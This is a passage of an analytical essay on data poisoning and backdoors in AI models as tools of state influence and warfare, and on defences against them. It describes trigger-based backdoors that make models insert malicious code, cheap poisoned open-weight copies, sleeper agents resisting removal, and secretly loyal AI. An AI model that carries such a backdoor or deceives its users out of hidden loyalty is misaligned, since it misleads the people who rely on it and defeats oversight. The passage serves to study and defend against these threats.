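A propagandist can accept uncertainty about whether the poisoning will work, since a campaign that influences two chatbots out of ten has still partly succeeded, but a military planner who needs an enemy system to fail on a certain day cannot. The attacker could test the backdoor, but every test on a closed model sends the trigger to the company that runs it. Testing an open-weight model carries less risk of exposure because the attacker can do it in private.

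### Many systems, including the attacker's own

Small Wars Journal warns that one operation against AI infrastructure could compromise healthcare, finance, logistics, intelligence analysis and military planning at once. It names China's Cyberspace Force, formed in April 2024, as a significant threat. A single act of poisoning could do this only if all those systems depended on the same data or model, and a hospital's chatbot and a bank's fraud detector may share no training data. The warning is more plausible when many companies build products on one base model, because each product can inherit that model's faults.

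Hershkovitz describes another way for one falsehood to spread widely. People and AI systems both rely on sources such as Wikipedia, so a false edit can mislead both. An analyst who checks a chatbot's answer against the article it learned from will find the same false claim in each.

This reach is also a problem for the attacker, because the poison can end up in models from its own country. Suppose a state gets 10,000 comments into Common Crawl's archive. At a survival rate of 4%, about 400 would end up in every corpus that developers in any country build with the same tools. The Chinese company JD, for example, also trained its model JoyAI-LLM Flash on Common Crawl pages. Poison could also spread when a developer trains one model on another's answers. The insecure coding that CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1 apparently spread this way.

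How much poisoning hurts the attacker depends on what the false data is about. Russia's government loses little if Russian chatbots repeat claims that its own television channels already make, but its engineers might use false engineering data. The United States would face another problem if it poisoned the open web, since the covert action law that Conti relies on forbids operations intended to influence American public opinion or media. Unintended effects might not break that rule, but the agency would still have misled American citizens.

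### How long the poison stays

Hershkovitz is especially concerned about dormant poisoning, which has no visible effect until a crisis or a particular trigger activates it. An attacker could put it in place years before a war, and the defender would not know which systems to trust.

How long the poison lasts may depend on its purpose. Clean post-training removed most of the bias that Graf and colleagues planted, but it did not remove Hu and colleagues' backdoor.

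Developers also replace their models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months after GPT-5.6 Sol. A new model may learn the same falsehood from archived pages, but it may also have different filters, more accurate training data or different post-training. The attacker therefore cannot assume that the poison still works. Systems that nobody updates are better targets. If a military builds a model into equipment and leaves it unchanged for ten years, a backdoor could last the whole time.

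The attacker also has to publish before a model's knowledge cut-off, so poisoning its pretraining data is of little use in a crisis that begins next week. False pages planted for the model to find through web search work much faster but are easier to block.

### Denying it

Large campaigns leave public evidence, as the Pravda network did, but Conti expects poison inserted by a human agent, such as an engineer inside a foreign laboratory, to be "nearly impossible to attribute". He also considers recruiting such an engineer the riskiest and most difficult method. Poisoning is attractive because it takes few resources, and a state that chooses this method gives up much of that advantage.

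Artists and protesters may also poison training data. Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures so that image models trained on them learn the wrong associations. In January 2026, The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a protest by people who described themselves as AI industry insiders. They asked website owners to link to deliberately flawed training data so that AI companies' crawlers would collect it. A developer who found such material might not be able to tell whether it came from a protester or an intelligence officer posing as one.

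This confusion could hurt a state that has done nothing. Conti warns that if a poisoned weapon killed civilians, its owner might blame the United States, especially if the owner had found signs of American interference. The owner could make the accusation even without such signs, and the United States would struggle to disprove it.

Secrecy also conflicts with Conti's hope that poisoning will make an enemy distrust its own AI and fall back on slower human decisions. An enemy that suspects nothing has no reason to lose trust until its systems start to fail, and one that finds the poison can repair or replace the model. A rumour of poisoning might cause as much distrust as actual poisoning, at less risk.

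### Aiming it

An attacker who posts poisoned text on the open web has little control over which models learn from it, but can use a trigger for some control over when a poisoned model misbehaves.

In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a security researcher tested this kind of targeting by fine-tuning five open-weight models to insert potentially malicious code whenever someone asked them to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The models included the planted code in every kernel change and behaved normally on every other task he tried. However, he could train the models directly. Hu and colleagues came closest to this precision through pretraining data, using a folder name as the trigger, but they needed far more text, and the command appeared in only about half of single attempts.

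Web text is easier to aim at a subject than at a country. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites in 14 US states. Researchers say its operators want chatbots to favour certain candidates. Small local races often have little online coverage, so a handful of fake articles could make up much of what a chatbot finds or learns about them. The sites suggest an attempt to influence chatbots, but they are not evidence that any model has learned from them.

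An expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) worries that someone could also make a model less helpful to people who use a particular language or ask about a particular culture. He thinks this would be harder to detect than a complete refusal. But many languages are spoken in more than one country, so a backdoor that made a model give bad advice in Chinese would affect people in Taiwan and Singapore as well as in China.

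US covert action requires the president's approval and notice to Congress. Conti would also apply principles from the law of armed conflict, although he accepts that they do not bind peacetime operations. He argues that planners should target only military systems and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. These safeguards depend on the poison reaching only the intended systems. If the enemy reuses a poisoned dataset to train a civilian system, the planner may never find out.

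### Military data and public chatbots

Conti's article describes drones that mistake American vehicles for something else and reconnaissance systems that misread terrain, which have little to do with public chatbots. Such systems often learn from labelled images that an army keeps private, so posting text on a website would not affect them. The attacker needs a hacker, a compromised supplier or a human agent. MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on space systems, lists similarly specialised targets, such as scientific archives, simulated scenes and the routine data that spacecraft send about their condition.

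Military AI can also fail without any change to the model. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that when militaries use AI to analyze large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a possible military strategy. They note that the US military uses the Maven Smart System for targeting decisions and other tasks in the conflict with Iran, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar systems. If an enemy feeds false sensor readings to such a system, the system may reach wrong conclusions even if its training data was clean. As with manipulated retrieval, removing the false readings solves the problem, unless the military has already trained a new model on them.

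Militaries are also linking their own systems to public data by using commercial models. Bresnick and Probasco cite reports that Iran used such models to find and target American bases. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that, to secure military AI, governments may need to keep it separate from commercial foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others adapt. Separation would close the route from a web page to a military system, but the military would lose the abilities of the best commercial models, and an insider could still poison the system.

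Conti thinks the United States is particularly exposed to retaliation because its military and related industries rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. He recommends building defences alongside the offensive programme. But he doesn't show that poisoning other countries' systems would make them less likely to poison American ones. If the United States expects to lose more than its rivals from such an exchange, it has a good reason not to start one.

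### Poisoned copies of open models

The surest way to poison a model is to download it, retrain it and offer the altered copy to others. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a security researcher at Manchester Metropolitan University and the security company Semgrep, showed that she had planted a backdoor in an open-weight model for less than US$100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026). It took her one hour, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* reports that the backdoor could let an attacker run code on a victim's computer or steal data.

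ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) says she needed just ten malicious training examples. Souly and colleagues needed more for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but ten is plausible for someone who controls every training setting. No one posting on the web has that control.

After this demonstration, an attacker must still get people to use the altered copy. ThreatCluster says the method exploits trust in popular sites for sharing models, such as Hugging Face. Someone who downloads only from the original developer avoids the altered copy but still has to trust that developer. A working draft on AI security policy by ekr (2026) therefore calls for trusted organisations to develop open-weight models as well as hosted ones. Datasets need the same care, because a developer can accidentally train a backdoor into its own model by using poisoned data. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues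 (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned saved models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

American politicians are more worried about where the original models come from. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the examples. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs call this use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

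These examples show that a backdoor in a widely used Chinese model might end up in many American products, but not that anyone has planted one. The political slant and insecure code that CAISI and CrowdStrike measured in Chinese models are not evidence of a deliberately planted backdoor either.

The Cipher Brief's *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation* (2026) treats the spread of these models as an influence operation in itself, one that "the world will download". Its writers, at Vanderbilt University, had studied internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese state. Those documents may show what GoLaxy wanted to do, but they are not evidence of how Alibaba or Moonshot trained a model. A model can also acquire a political slant from state media or post-training without anyone planning to influence foreigners.

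Replacing Chinese models with American ones would reduce the Chinese government's opportunities to interfere, but it would not stop anyone from altering a copy of an American model or keep planted web pages out of American training data.

### What governments ask for, and what Forethought would add

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance advises organisations to record where their data came from, restrict who can change it, and use cryptographic hashes and digital signatures to detect tampering. It warns against assuming that large web datasets are clean, and suggests that organisations using someone else's data or model ask the supplier to certify that it contains no known compromised data.

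The advice is voluntary, and its technical checks mainly protect data after someone has collected it. A matching hash does not show that the original article was true.

The EU requires summaries of training data, but those published so far are too vague to show whether a model was trained on a particular article.

Forethought proposes much stronger measures, with three levels of protection, because it fears that a secretly loyal AI would pass its loyalty on to the models it helped to build.

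| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the finished model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop anyone from secretly replacing a model already in use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep a tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |

In January 2026 Forethought suspected that the leading companies were still at Plan C. Under Plan A, a company could filter the data before training and keep everything it used, so that auditors could search it later. The text itself would not take up much space. At about four bytes a token, Olmo 3's main dataset comes to

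5.9 trillion × 4 bytes ≈ 24 terabytes,

which fits on one or two large hard drives. Securing every stage at which an employee could add data is probably harder.

Forethought also wants researchers to test defences in contests, with one team planting poison and another trying to find it. The defenders could, for instance, plant ten passwords of their own, train the model to ignore them, and see whether this also disables the attacker's password. Nobody knows whether that would work, and in the sleeper-agent experiments, adversarial training made the backdoors harder to find.

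Forethought would put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. It expects companies to adopt Plan A eventually, but Plan B would matter most if superhuman AI arrived within a few years. Plan C gets little because better machine learning cannot stop someone from swapping one model for another.

### The Veldon Dam in a flood

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants officials to hesitate when the Veldon Dam is in danger. It publishes 2,000 articles on 300 new websites, all claiming that the dam passed its inspection. It also uploads a copy of a popular open-weight model, altered to answer that the dam is safe whenever someone asks about evacuation. A year later, the local emergency office uses both a commercial chatbot trained on the articles and a contractor's app built on the altered model.

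| Response | The 2,000 articles | The altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Allied guidance | Every hash would match, because nobody changed the articles after the crawl. The developer could honestly certify that it knew of no compromised data. | The contractor would catch it by comparing its hash with the original developer's. |
| EU summary | It might name Common Crawl. The 300 small sites would probably not be among the top 10% of domains. | It would catch nothing, since the attacker has no reason to publish an honest summary. |
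| Forethought's Plan A | Filters would probably pass well-written local news. Once someone noticed the false answer, the developer could find the articles in its records. | The original developer's records would not mention it. The contractor would need its own checks on which model it was running. |

Microsoft's scanner might find the backdoor in the altered copy, but it was not designed to find false information like that in the commercial chatbot.

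None of the three responses would reliably have stopped the articles from misleading the chatbot before the flood. Hershkovitz recommends that organisations assume some poisoning will succeed and practise making decisions when an AI's answers are plausible but unreliable. The emergency office could adopt a simple rule that nobody cancels an evacuation until an engineer has read the original inspection report.
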